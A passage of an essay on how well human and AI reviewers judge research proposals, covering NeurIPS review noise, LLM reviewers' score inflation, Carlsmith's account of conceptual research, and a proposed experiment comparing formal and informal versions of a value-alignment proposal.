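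Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the first experiment in 2014, later estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They also followed the papers for seven years and found no relationship between scores and later citations among accepted papers, although higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

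Their estimate helps explain why ratings before and after were only weakly related in the study of untested ideas. If half of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects the paper and the rest is personal, two reviewers' scores will have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging reduces the personal part, so the average scores of two groups of four reviewers will have a correlation of 0.8. Even with this much disagreement, then, the ratings before and after could have been strongly related. The weak relationship suggests that people reading the proposals lacked information they needed. This isn't conclusive, because correlations from about 20 ideas are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.6.

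A forum that screens short summaries should therefore use several readers. In the earlier example, one reader of 1,000 summaries kept 14 of the 20 promising proposals. If a second reader is equally good and makes independent mistakes, and the forum keeps every proposal that either reader likes, it will keep about 18 of the 20. The two readers also let through nearly twice as many weak proposals, so the time spent per promising idea rises from about 12 hours to 17. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two readers from the same forum are likely to overlook the same things.

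### Language models as reviewers

An author who can't get people to read a proposal can ask a language model instead, but models usually give higher scores than people do. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares models' ratings with human ones for papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. People had given 168 of the 2023 papers an average of about 6 out of 10. Models gave 95 of these an 8 and only 26 a 5 or lower. The inflation was smaller for papers that people had rated highly.

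*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that reviews written entirely by models gave higher scores than human reviews did to papers of every quality, and that the scores barely rose as the papers got better. An author could correct for a reviewer who was always 2 points too generous, but if a model gives almost everything a 7, subtracting 2 points doesn't help anyone tell a good paper from a bad one.

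Reviews by different AI models vary a lot in how much praise they contain. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by people.

Human and AI reviewers also differ in how much attention they pay to mathematics. *PRAIB* (2026) reports that 43% of human reviews engaged seriously with a paper's equations or formal results, compared with 76% of reviews by GPT-5, 69% by Qwen, 33% by Gemma and 29% by DeepSeek. GPT-5 also did so for about two thirds of the papers whose human reviewers had not. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research finding that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

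A model that reads equations closely may find more errors, so its attention to them doesn't show that it favours them. To measure favouritism, someone would have to repeat Eriksson's experiment with models as the readers. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses a suitable method, in which model reviewers see different versions of the same paragraph and researchers compare the models' scores and the weaknesses they list. It also warns that a higher score isn't evidence that the claims are better supported.

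A model's score is therefore of little use to an author with an informal idea about values, but its objections may help, because the author can check a counterexample without trusting the model's judgement.

### Why conceptual work is harder to check

In a 2025 essay about using AI systems to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a general account of which research people can judge well. He distinguishes three ways of checking. Sometimes people only have to watch a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In most sciences, they rely on experiments, formal methods such as proofs, or both. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and never see the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates.

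Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging the sciences, where experts agree on a great deal, and a rather weak record of judging conceptual work. He also thinks sciences are harder to judge when experiments are harder to run, as in economics, or in neuroscience, where researchers are limited in what they can do to a living brain. Philosophers' disagreement about ethics fits this pattern. In a 2020 survey, roughly a third of them favoured each of the three main theories, which are based on duties, consequences and character.

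This is the best general argument for preferring proposals about values that come with mathematics or experiments. But Carlsmith also counts making alignment concepts more formal as conceptual research. Anyone with the training can check the theorem about the villagers, but people can only think and argue about whether its definitions are adequate.

Carlsmith still believes that thinking about a question provides some evidence, and that philosophy and ethics have made progress. Some arguments about AI began as pure speculation and became testable as the systems improved. For example, researchers later tested the worry about learned goals in CoinRun. He calls work "conceptual" only if nobody can test it before they have to rely on it, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count. He also finds current models decent at philosophy, and better than most smart undergraduates. Automating conceptual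 research might be easier in one respect, because nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish.

Philosophy's track record may also look worse than it is. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1912 that once people have definite knowledge about a subject, they stop calling it philosophy, as happened with astronomy and psychology. If questions move to the sciences once people learn to answer them, philosophers will always look bad at answering questions.

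Disagreement about conclusions can also hide agreement about arguments. Philosophers had often defined knowledge as a true belief that a person has good reason to hold. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in a paper of about three pages. In a simpler case, which goes back to Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true and they have a good reason for it, but most people would say they don't know the time. Most philosophers soon accepted that the definition had failed, and they still disagree about what should replace it. So people can judge conceptual work well when the task is to reject a definition, and rejection also seems to be what NeurIPS committees do best when reviewing papers.

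Carlsmith also says that people judge work partly by where it came from, which helps explain why strangers have a harder time than colleagues. A researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and will read a vague passage more charitably. With an unknown author, or an AI, the reader has mostly the text to go on. Carlsmith adds that people in the field disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so the feedback an author gets may depend heavily on who reads the proposal.

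He discusses ways to help the reader, such as splitting a difficult judgement into smaller ones or having AI systems argue about it, and says it is an open question how much these can help. He suggests that a large team of average online workers would still struggle to assess a new result in string theory, even if each of them checked only a small piece of it.

### Testing two versions of one proposal

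Neither Eriksson nor Si and colleagues used proposals about values. Comparing existing formal papers on values with informal ones would not show how mathematics affects readers' judgment, because the papers differ in much more than notation. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that they defined value alignment in varied and often shallow ways, if they defined it at all. Some authors meant that a machine and a person should have matching objective functions, while others meant something closer to choosing which social norms to prefer. If readers judged a paper of the first kind better than one of the second, nobody could tell whether the mathematics or the idea had made the difference.

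A fair test would keep the idea the same. Researchers could take the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, and write it in four versions:

- plain prose
- the same prose with a few undefined symbols added
- definitions and a formula
- the formula together with the example of the village well

Every version would contain the same flaw, such as ignoring the order in which people learn the facts. The researchers would give each reader one version at random and ask them to rate the proposal, find its main flaw, and say whether they would be willing to discuss it with the author.

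If formal statements make ideas easier to judge, readers of the formula should find the flaw more often than readers of the prose. If readers are only impressed by notation, the version with undefined symbols should get higher ratings even though its readers find the flaw no more often. The researchers would need about 170 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who find the flaw.

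They would also need more than one flaw. The missing order is easy to spot in uᵢ(a, T), so testing only that flaw would favour the formula. The objection about the husband who learns all of his wife's unkind thoughts is easier to think of in prose, because the symbol *T* doesn't bring a marriage to mind.
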